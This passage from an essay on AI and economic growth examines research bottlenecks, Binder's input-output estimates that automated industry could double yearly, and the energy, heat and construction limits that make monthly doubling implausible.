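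Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The research still involved people, but the proof is strong evidence that AI can contribute to the hardest kinds of reasoning, and that a shortage of clever ideas may soon stop being the main limit in some fields.

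A computer can check a proof in hours or days, but nobody can test a new seed faster than the plant grows. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes about five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even computer chip research requires physical experiments, and that factories then need months to adopt the new technology.

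Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a rule from computer design called Amdahl's law to this problem. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. Making 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the project by only about 65 percent. For research to go 77 times as fast, as yearly doubling of productivity would require, steps that AI cannot speed up could make up no more than 1.3 percent of the time a project takes today. Hardly any field that works with physical materials meets that condition.

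AI could get around part of this limit by making some experiments unnecessary. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Better predictions would mean fewer failed prototypes, and simulations could replace some of the remaining prototypes. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the measurements it is based on, and new materials and medicines are often useful because they behave in ways nobody has measured.

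For similar reasons, the economist Benjamin Jones expects AI's effect to vary widely between fields. In his *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. Software and cancer drugs could therefore progress at very different speeds even if the same AI worked on both.

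Progress in one field may also do little for others. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that new ideas for making pizza are not necessarily new ideas for making hamburgers. Better AI can help with research on almost anything, but it still has to produce separate discoveries for steel, batteries and housing before the whole economy becomes more productive.

Some models suggest these discoveries could come quickly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in each field helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious. They find that automating production would be enough to raise growth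 dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

The six-year result shows how strongly different fields could reinforce each other, but it does not reliably predict when this would happen. If AI software improved ten times as fast, its efficiency would double every two weeks. If the number of AI researchers doubled at the same pace, the research equation with β at 3 implies that productivity across the economy would eventually double every six weeks. To keep that pace, a single three-month test of a new battery would have to lead to a fourfold improvement, and a two-year test of a new building material to an improvement of more than 150,000-fold.

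The software gains would also run out. Forethought estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that AI software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reaches physical limits, which is about 40 doublings. If each one doubled the number of AI researchers, and each doubling of productivity took three doublings of research effort, software alone could sustain about 13 doublings of productivity. Output could double yearly with only a 5.6-fold improvement in productivity, so this would be more than enough, provided that researchers could test their ideas in time.

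## Calculations of how fast physical production could double

The estimate that machines would have to become 5.6 times as productive assumes capital worth three years of output, roughly the average for a whole economy. Much of that capital is housing, shops and offices, which do little to produce more machines. An economy that concentrated on mines, steel mills and machine factories might double much faster without any new technology.

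Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated that physical production could double about once a year if machines did all the work and people reinvested everything the machines produced. His series of posts on the subject began with *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reached a similar figure for robot factories. Binder's calculation shows what is feasible with known production methods. It does not estimate how likely full automation is or when it would happen.

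### A two-sector example

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the amount of electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium, or the amount of aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and that he came within a couple of percentage points.

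The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if people reinvest all its output. This is now called the von Neumann growth rate, and an economy with only two industries is enough to show how it works:

- Steel mills need two machines for every tonne of steel they make in a year.
- Machine factories need one machine for every machine they make in a year, and half a tonne of steel to build it from.

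Suppose the economy has 200 machines, half of them in each industry. The mills make 50 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the factories to build 100 new machines. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, 20 of the new ones replace old ones and 80 add to the stock. The economy grows at a continuous rate of 80/200, or 0.4 a year, and doubles in 1.7 years. No other division of the machines allows faster steady growth.

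If both industries ran their machines for twice as many hours, the same 200 machines would build 200 new ones a year. As long as the machines did not wear out faster, growth would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 a year, and the economy would double in about nine months.

Growth is slower if the economy starts with the wrong mix of industries. With 150 machines in the mills and only 50 in the factories, the economy can build 50 machines a year. After replacing worn-out machines, it grows by 15% a year. The extra steel is useless until there are more factories to turn it into machines.

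For any number of industries, the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in the new machines. Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital the economy needs to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of outputs satisfies the equation.

### Replacing the workers

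Binder applies the equation to 398 US industries, using government tables for 2017, the most recent year with this much detail. Other data show each industry's stock of equipment and structures and how fast it wears out. Binder also counts public roads, water systems and power utilities, which brings the capital stock to about $34 trillion.

Binder first assumes that labour is free and that industries otherwise make everything as they do now. Output then grows at a rate of 0.61 a year, which doubles it in 1.1 years. In the simple growth formula, s/v − δ, with all output saved and 5 percent depreciation, that rate corresponds to capital worth about 18 months of output instead of three years.

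The ratio is lower because the fastest-growing economy has a very different mix of industries from the United States today. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Consumer goods not needed for production disappear.

The 0.61 figure is also based on plants' current hours. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, with no limit on hours but with realistic pauses for maintenance. If every industry produced at that level, growth would be 0.85. If plants ran all 168 hours of the week, it would be 1.38. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between these two figures.

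The next step is to pay for machines to replace the workers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, about as much as a car, and does the work of four full-time employees by running almost around the clock. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the $30,000 price depends on mass production.

Binder starts from the same estimate of the human brain's computing capacity as Erdil and Besiroglu. In this calculation, a server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people, partly because people work only about 2,000 hours a year.

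At these prices, replacing workers lowers growth at emergency use only from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. That is a reduction in growth of about 40 percent, though Binder's August summary calls the effect of a tenfold increase insignificant. A tenfold error in the cost is quite possible, since plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude.

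Binder's result is more believable in one important respect than the fastest growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which spread the same equipment over sixty times as many workers. Binder leaves each industry's equipment and materials as they were in 2017, so the result does not depend on robots working with almost no tools.

### Mining, building delays and consumption

The table shows how Binder's growth rate falls as each further cost is added, with the doubling time in brackets.

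| Cost added | Plants used as now | Emergency use | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Harder mining, costlier energy | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Building delays | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
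| Consumption | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

If nothing is consumed, output doubles in 1.2 years at emergency use and in 9 months with around-the-clock use. With consumption, doubling takes 2.2 years at emergency use and 1.2 years with around-the-clock use.

Metals account for little of the fall in the third row. Copper is the main concern among them, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about that much again from poorer ore. Copper ore contained about 2 percent metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now. Once the economy was ten times its present size, miners would be digging ore that contained 0.15 percent copper, and they would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do now.

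When ore contains less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is abundant and can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though this makes the equipment somewhat bulkier. The fastest-growing economy mostly needs steel, and iron ore hardly gets more difficult to mine. Poorer ores are a much smaller problem than energy, and Binder estimates that they reduce growth by only about 0.02.

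Construction time slows growth because materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing. If the economy grows at rate g and materials sit unused for T years, a factory ties up e^(gT) times as much capital as it would without the delay. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a six-month delay is equivalent to a 34 percent increase in the factory's price.

Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days. If structures had an average wait of two years, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48 per year before accounting for harder mining, and output would still double in about 17 months.

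Consumption has a larger effect than any of these. Binder calculates it with the same kind of formula as Korinek and Suh. In Binder's results, people reinvest 51 to 60 percent of the output left after replacing worn-out capital, far more than they do now. If they reinvested only a fifth, growth at emergency use would be about 12 percent a year, and output would double every six years.

Binder argues that competition would push reinvestment up. Suppose two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything, but only the first does so and the second reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. This is a good reason to expect high reinvestment during an arms race, but a weaker one in peacetime, when voters might prefer to enjoy some of the new wealth.

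### Checks on the data

The result is not specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using less detailed tables that cover only 45 industries. The results for Ireland and Britain are unreliable, because multinational companies' accounting inflates Irish output and the British capital data appear to contain an error. Among the other 16 countries, doubling times range from 1.0 years in Finland and France to 1.8 years in Germany. The average is 1.3 years, the same as for the United States in these tables.

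A weakness of both calculations is that they value capital after depreciation. A machine halfway through its life might count for half its original price, even if it still produces nearly as much as a new one. A rapidly growing economy has to pay full price for almost all its machines. If existing capital is worth two thirds of what it would cost new, the free-labour growth rate falls from 0.61 to about 0.4. New machines would need less replacement in their early years, partly offsetting this drop.

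### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann growth rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Like the two-sector economy with too many steel mills, the United States has the wrong mix. It makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too few machines and metals. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (Binder, 2026) estimates how long changing the mix would take after full automation.

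This model has 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides what to build so that the economy grows as fast as possible in the long run without consumption falling below its current level. Output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months because both industries start small. Utilities, which mainly supply electricity, grow most slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations require a lot of capital. Since everything else needs energy, Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

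At emergency use, with no building delays and no growth in consumption, energy output doubles for the first time after 2.4 years. The second doubling takes another 1.4 years and the third 1.1 years. The next table includes building delays and consumption that rises as the economy grows.

| Share of output saved | Building delay | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
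| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Saving more than about 70 percent of output would not shorten it, because the industries that make machines and buildings could not expand any faster. Converting the country's existing buildings and equipment, worth about $50 trillion, would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses are of little use for making machines.

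A simpler calculation in the same post assumes that investors put 13 percent of GDP each year into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it produces. Total output then doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent of GDP, less than a hundredth as much, it still doubles in about twelve years. The initial amount soon matters little because the sector multiplies its own capital quickly.

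The number of robots rises from almost none to 20 million by about the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. As a check, Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. This estimate supports the early part of the build-up, but not the later growth.

These times are probably somewhat too short as forecasts for after full automation, because the calculations assume a planner who never misjudges what to build and starts with working designs for every robot and automated factory. Real companies would lose time to mistakes and to arguments over land and permits. But they would probably have built many robots and power stations before machines could do every job, which would give them a head start.

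### Other ways of making things

Today's factories are designed around human workers and their wages. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026), Binder asks how much faster production could double if firms redesigned it for robots, using only methods that exist now or existed at some point since 1947.

The calculation starts from a growth rate of 0.68 at emergency use, with a separate delay for each industry. The delays assume that builders always work at the fastest demonstrated pace and never wait for a permit. Without people, firms no longer need offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers, and removing these raises the growth rate to 0.88. Binder is more confident about this change than about any of the others.

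Three more changes raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41, a doubling time of about six months:

- AI manages average factories more like the best ones.
- Firms replace some of their machinery with extra robot labour, now that labour is cheap.
- Firms build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

The last of these makes sense because a machine's later years hardly matter when growth is so fast. If an economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life.

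Binder also looks at how US industries have changed since 1947. Firms have saved labour by installing more machinery, so they now need more capital for each unit of output. As a result, the growth rate that would be possible with free labour has more than halved. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment for a robot economy than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery.

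Binder therefore let a computer choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 goods similar enough to compare. Growth is 1.12 when the calculation includes only the goods that are easiest to compare and removes everything that exists for human workers. It is between 1.69 and 1.84 with all 97 goods and most of the other changes.

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. This assumes people reinvest everything. If they reinvest half, doubling takes about 8 to 17 months.

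The evidence for the faster end of this range is weak. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment by making it less durable, and no measurements support those estimates. Binder also did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the new mix of methods. The evidence reasonably supports doubling in about eight months with full reinvestment, but not in four.

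Building delays also make each further gain harder. If a dollar of capital produces a dollars' worth of new capital a year, and that new capital takes T years to become useful, the growth rate g satisfies

g × e^(gT) = a

With a six-month wait, raising the amount of new capital that each dollar of capital produces a year from $1 to $4 increases the annual growth rate only from 0.70 to 1.7. For output to double every month with the same wait, each dollar would have to produce more than $500 of new capital a year.

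An engineer who commented on Part 3 got a much shorter doubling time, about five weeks, by assuming machinery a fifth of normal size. Small machines finish most steps faster, though the engineer allows for exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. The miniature factories could later build full-sized ones. But nobody has run an industrial economy in miniature, whereas Binder's figures come from industries that have operated at full scale.

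### Chips, fuel and storage

Chip production is one of the least certain parts of the calculation. Doubling the supply of advanced chips every year would require doubling the supply of some of the most complicated machines anyone makes, each with its own long supply chain. Binder, posting as djbinder, told a reader that chips account for too little of the economy's capital to hold back growth, and that companies could make up for long waits by expanding production more. He added that he had not studied the question in detail, and that the bottleneck could be hidden within a larger industry in the data.

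Binder's calculation may misstate how much capital chip plants need. Its capital figures divide the economy into only about 70 broad industries, so it assigns a chip plant the same amount of capital per dollar of output as the rest of electronics manufacturing. New AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every nine months, which shows that part of the chip industry can grow very fast. But some of that growth came from better chips, and the calculation assumes that chips do not improve.

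Oil would run short after one or two doublings. Producers can still recover about 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned during the expansion, and that a fivefold increase would use 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large as today's. Coal would last even longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

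Switching to electricity avoids the shortage but slows growth. For emergency use, including robots and computing but not building delays, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.79 with fossil fuels. At projected 2030 costs, the rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage.

The main results therefore understate how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth, since they subtract only 0.09 for costlier mining and energy combined. With similar building delays, the solar economy would grow at about 0.4 a year. It would double in about 21 months if people reinvested everything, and in about three and a half years if they reinvested half. Binder's August summary likewise puts the doubling time of an economy that stops burning fossil fuels closer to two years than to one.

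Even that result is optimistic because it assumes four hours of battery storage, which would not last through the night, let alone a week of cloud. Factories could shut down after dark, but they would lose much of the benefit of running around the clock. Adding more batteries would take capital away from growth. These results assume current technology or modest improvements to it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, Binder considers solar panels that would take far less energy to make.

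### Buyers and the remaining human work

Binder assumes that someone will want all these machines. Industries and governments could buy them even if consumers did not. But Binder measures physical output, which could double much more often than GDP.

The assumption of full automation matters more, although Binder's calculation does not require every job to be automated. Fast growth requires machines that can build, mine, manufacture and generate power, but they do not have to be able to replace doctors or babysitters.

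Binder also argues that a few remaining human tasks would not limit production for some time. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of labour. The weak-link formula gives the same result when tasks cannot substitute for each other at all. But almost everyone would have to move into the remaining jobs. If those jobs involved repairing chip-making equipment, most former office workers could not do them without years of training.

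Jones and Tonetti expect the remaining human tasks to limit output for decades, because machines take them over only gradually. Binder's calculation is compatible with this because it starts after machines have taken over nearly all the work. Binder says that current AI is not close to that point, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder, similarly thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026).

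Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That difference determines whether yearly doubling by 2040 is possible. In the fastest case in Part 2, with no building delays, energy output is doubling about once a year by the fifth year after full automation, so machines would have to be able to do nearly all industrial work by about 2035. If they could do so at the start of 2035, but people saved half of output and building delays averaged six months, energy output would first double in 2039 and double again in 2041.

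## Why monthly doubling is considered implausible

Binder's central estimate is that physical production could double every four to eight months if people reinvested everything and used only methods that industries have already tried. Doubling every month requires a continuous growth rate of 8.3 a year, four times the rate at the fast end of that range. Several people have nevertheless proposed doubling times of a month or less. Some describe a particular future economy. Others estimate how fast any technology could ever let production grow, and those estimates are weak evidence about what will happen by 2040.

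### Who has proposed it

Robin Hanson, whose extrapolation from past growth modes gave doubling times of weeks, also described an economy that might grow that fast. People would scan human brains in enough detail to run them as computer programs, then make as many copies as they had computers for. Hanson calls these emulated minds "ems". He wrote in Angle Journal (2015) that factories in an em economy could produce ems to run the machines as quickly as they produced the machines.

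Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, repeats the extrapolation with only the last two transitions. Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If the next transition followed the same pattern, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold and the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month", as quoted by Econlib (2008). These numbers do not quite fit together, because 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. In a later talk on *The Age of Em*, his book about ems, Hanson put the doubling time at roughly a month. He expected the transition sometime in the next century or so, and thought that monthly doubling would last a year or two.

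In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots build more robots without human help, and their numbers initially double about once a year. In the last stage, tiny machines that assemble products atom by atom (a form of nanotechnology) double in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. Yearly doubling relies on factories similar to existing ones, but nobody has built the machines that the last stage requires.

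Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, thinks the economy could eventually double in well under a year, and the energy supply in about a month. In a June 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he thought it more likely than not that a transition of this general kind would clearly begin within 20 years, but he gave no date for monthly doubling. He also expects growth to slow once industry runs short of natural resources.

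### Capital worth six weeks of output

Ems or robots would end the shortage of workers, but they would still need equipment. Even if people reinvested everything, the economy could double every month only if all its machines, buildings, roads and power lines together were worth at most about six weeks of output (a capital-output ratio of 0.12 years). If people consumed half of output, the limit would be about three weeks.

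The ratio of capital to annual output is about three years for a whole economy today, and about 18 months for Binder's economy of mines, mills and machine factories with free labour. To double every month, even that economy would have to produce more than twelve times as much with the same capital. The $34 trillion of capital in Binder's US data would have to produce about $280 trillion of goods a year, more than the whole world produces now.

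Shulman calculates a much shorter payback time for computer chips. In his example, a leading AI chip costs about $30,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If software could use it to do work worth $100 an hour, the chip would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous use.

Chipmakers set prices on the assumption that their factories will run for years. Shulman points out that TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and sales of about $70 billion. To double that plant and equipment every month, it would have to invest at a rate of about $830 billion a year, twelve times its sales. He argues, however, that chips could become far more expensive and still be a bargain compared with skilled workers.

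That holds only while AI workers are scarce. Once they are plentiful, an hour of their work will no longer sell for $100. Making more chips also requires more chipmaking machines, however high chip prices rise. Other industries would have to build those machines, and those industries would have to double their output every month too.

### Energy sources that repay their cost in 44 days

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If all the energy from existing panels went into making new ones, the supply could grow at a rate of one divided by the payback time. The payback time must therefore be no more than about 17 months for the energy supply to double every year, and no more than 44 days for it to double every month.

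Binder finds that the main ways of producing energy today have payback times of around a year. Shulman cites studies that put the payback time of thin-film solar panels in equatorial deserts at about two thirds of a year, which would still have to be more than five times shorter for monthly doubling. Binder calculates a payback time of about 19 months for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from solar panels, which is 13 times too long.

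Published energy payback times are also too low for a fast-growing economy, as Shulman acknowledges. They spread the energy needed to build a panel factory over all the panels it will make during its life. In an economy that doubles every month, the average piece of capital is 44 days old, so the factory has to recover the energy used to build it from about six weeks of production. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the energy needed to build a solar-powered factory would make the factory's minimum doubling time longer than Davidson and Hadshar allowed.

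According to Binder, wind and hydroelectric power are too limited in scale for an economy many times larger, and nuclear power stations take too long to build. But in Binder's US data, oil and gas extraction takes about 41 days to produce as much energy as was put into it. That is just fast enough for monthly doubling, although the fuel would soon run out.

Even then, energy would be only one obstacle. In the same calculation, the economy as a whole can grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year with fossil fuels, which means it doubles in about seven months. If energy were free, the rate would rise to about 1.5 and the doubling time would fall to five and a half months. Growth would then depend on how quickly industry could make steel and machine tools.

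Shulman expects solar power to improve enough for energy supply to double in about a month. Solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and cost about $1 now. He argues that another tenfold improvement is well within physical limits and would be enough, even after paying for the factories. At the average pace of the past 70 years, prices would take a little over 20 years to fall tenfold again, though AI might speed that up.

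A solar panel's price is a poor guide to the energy needed to make it, because the price can fall without that energy falling. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and Binder reports that this ratio has hardly changed in decades. Most of the energy savings would therefore have to come from using much less material.

### Solar panels as thin as plastic sheeting

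Binder designed such a system in Part 4 of his series, allowing for decades of engineering advances but not nanotechnology. Its panels are plastic sheets that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and contain two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. Robots would unroll the sheets on the ground and fasten them with steel staples. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night.

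Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel helps it survive outdoors for decades. Binder's panels need to last only one year, since durability hardly matters when growth is this fast. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. This would fall to about three days if every material took only the theoretical minimum of energy to make.

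The factories need energy too. Once Binder includes the factories and the time needed to build them, the fastest doubling time for this version is 16 days. It stays between about ten days and a month for all four versions he considers, even if materials wait 12 days between steps. If factories need as much capital as today's but there are no delays, the fastest doubling time is 32 days.

This is good evidence that physics does not rule out an energy supply that doubles every month, but it is much weaker evidence about the economy. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but vehicles, robots and chips might not, because they have long supply chains and are harder to make. He also says their limits are harder to work out from basic physics.

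Some parts of the energy system are unproven as well. The catalyst in the batteries has to work for a year, or almost 9,000 hours, but in tests it has lasted only hundreds of hours. AI could find better materials faster, but engineers would still want to leave some panels outside for a year before covering a desert with them. An economy that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold during that year.

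Forethought's July 2026 interview with Binder covered thermodynamic limits and the fastest-replicating organisms, but the main result was still that the economy could double about once a year. That estimate is based on existing factories, while the estimate of a few weeks assumes an energy system that nobody has built.

### Factories that take months to build

Suppose a company starts building a factory in January and opens it in July. If the economy doubles every month, it will be 64 times as large by then. The steel used in January could instead have gone into machines that doubled six times by July. Using a dollar's worth of steel in January therefore costs the company as much as spending $64 on the day the factory opens.

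Tesla built its Shanghai factory in just 168 days, but an economy that doubled every month would grow about 46-fold in that time. Although builders add materials gradually, an average delay of even one month between adding materials and finishing the factory would double its effective cost.

Binder's energy calculation avoids most of this cost by assuming that most factories take only two or three weeks to build. These times are estimates from the AI model Claude, which allowed a day or two to produce the materials, a week or two for construction, and extra time to heat furnaces slowly enough that their linings do not crack. Robots could work at night and prefabricate many of the parts, so such times may be possible for simple plants, but they would be astonishingly short for a chip factory.

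### How many doublings there is room for

If energy use rises in proportion to output, an economy that doubles every month soon runs out of energy, however good its technology. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. That is enough for fewer than 12 doublings.

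Even 3,000 times today's energy may be too high, because it would require capturing about a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth, including what falls on the oceans. Binder's panels would produce about 330 times today's energy if they covered all the land on Earth, including farms and cities. The table compares these limits with others.

| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings | Time at monthly doubling |
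|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth as much as doubling carbon dioxide | 100 | 6.6 | 7 months |
| Binder's solar panels cover all land | 330 | 8.4 | 8 months |
| Solar power on Earth, including the oceans | 3,000 | 11.6 | Just under 12 months |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 | 13.1 | 13 months |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to boiling point | 22,000 | 14.4 | 14 months |
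| Everything the Sun emits | 19 trillion | 44 | 3.7 years |

Materials might run short even earlier. Binder calculates that known reserves of caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite layers, would run out at around five times today's energy use. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might do without caesium. Tin would become scarce at around 55 times today's energy use.

Nuclear fusion could not sustain monthly doubling for long. Fusion reactors could burn deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater. According to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), the deuterium in the oceans contains about 25 billion times as much energy as people use in a year. If energy use doubled every month, this supply would last just over three years.

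Heat would become a problem much sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Solar panels mostly avoid this because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale sand does. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add new heat.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long this heat would take to bring the Earth's surface to 100°C. The time equals a constant divided by the growth rate of energy use. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, gives the constant as 10.0. If energy use grew at 15 percent a year, the surface would reach 100°C in 67 years. With yearly doubling it would take about 14 years, and with monthly doubling about 14 months.

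The constant of 10.0 implies a starting temperature of about −19°C, roughly what the Earth's would be without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of about 15°C lowers the constant to 9.3, so the Earth would reach the boiling point about one doubling sooner. *The Kelvin Limit* points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable well before then. A hundredfold increase in energy from sources other than the Sun, which takes fewer than seven doublings, would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

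Space offers far more energy. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, enough for 31 more doublings. But a spacecraft takes about seven months to reach Mars with today's rockets, and in that time an economy doubling every month would grow more than 100-fold. Orbits near the Earth and the Moon are much closer, but industry there would have to grow almost from nothing.

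An economy that doubles every year would also reach these limits, in about 8 to 12 years. They are therefore an argument against long periods of very fast growth, but do not by themselves prevent output from doubling in a single month.

But an economy would have to speed up before it could double in a month, and the doublings along the way would use up some of the room for growth. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times for each doubling in its growth rate. Going from yearly to monthly doubling requires a 12-fold rise in the growth rate, so by that estimate the number of robots would first have to double between 3.6 and 18 times. If it doubles three times for each doubling in the growth rate, the total is almost 11, which would use up nearly all the room for growth that sunlight on Earth provides.

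If robots used only a small share of the world's energy at the start, their numbers could double many times before energy ran short. But total output would grow much more slowly than the number of robots until robots made up a large part of the economy.

### More output from the same energy

Output could keep growing after energy use reached the heat limit if people found ways to produce more with each unit of energy. Each tenfold gain in efficiency would make room for another 3.3 doublings of output. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that efficiency cannot get around the heat limit, which is true of energy use but not necessarily of output.

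How much efficiency can improve depends on what the economy makes. In Binder's solar system, making every material with the theoretical minimum of energy would cut the energy needed by a factor of three to four, enough for two doublings at most. Computing could improve much more. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could do about 200 times as much computation per unit of energy with current types of technology, and about three million times as much before reaching a basic physical limit, allowing between 7 and 22 doublings.

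An economy of emulated human minds could double more often than one that produced mainly steel and concrete, because much of its output would be thinking. This is the strongest argument for Hanson's one or two years of monthly doubling, or 12 to 24 doublings. Once energy use stopped growing, though, the amount of computing done per unit of energy would have to double every month. Chipmakers would have to design, test and begin mass-producing each generation of chips within weeks of the last.

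### Organisms that double in hours or days

Some living things copy themselves much faster than once a month. Shulman points out that cyanobacteria, microscopic organisms that live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed, a small floating plant, in a couple of days. Fruit flies, which have bodies, senses and tiny brains, can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. The laws of physics therefore allow complicated objects to copy themselves quickly, and advanced technology might come close to what organisms do.

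Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that larger and more complex organisms take longer to reproduce. Mice probably need a couple of months to double their numbers, and human populations grow by only about 4 percent a year even in very good conditions. An economy that makes computer chips might grow more like a human population than a bacterial one.

Shulman accepts that the trend is real but thinks much of it comes from a shortage of food. Wild chickens spend a lot of energy searching for food, whereas farm breeds with unlimited feed grow very large in six weeks. People also spend years learning, while a trained AI model can be copied in full to a new computer. These are good reasons to think robots could multiply faster than people.

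However, a farm chicken grows so fast because people and machines grow and mill its feed and heat its barn. A doubling time for the whole system would have to include the fields, the mill and the barn. The same is true of a robot factory that buys its steel and chips.

Cyanobacteria come closer to making everything they need, but they have a much easier job than an economy. Their raw materials are dissolved in the water around them, and nothing inside a cell has to travel more than a few thousandths of a millimetre. Binder notes that such organisms cannot generate electricity, build large solid structures or send energy over long distances. An economy has to do all three, as well as mine ore, refine it and move it between thousands of specialised factories.

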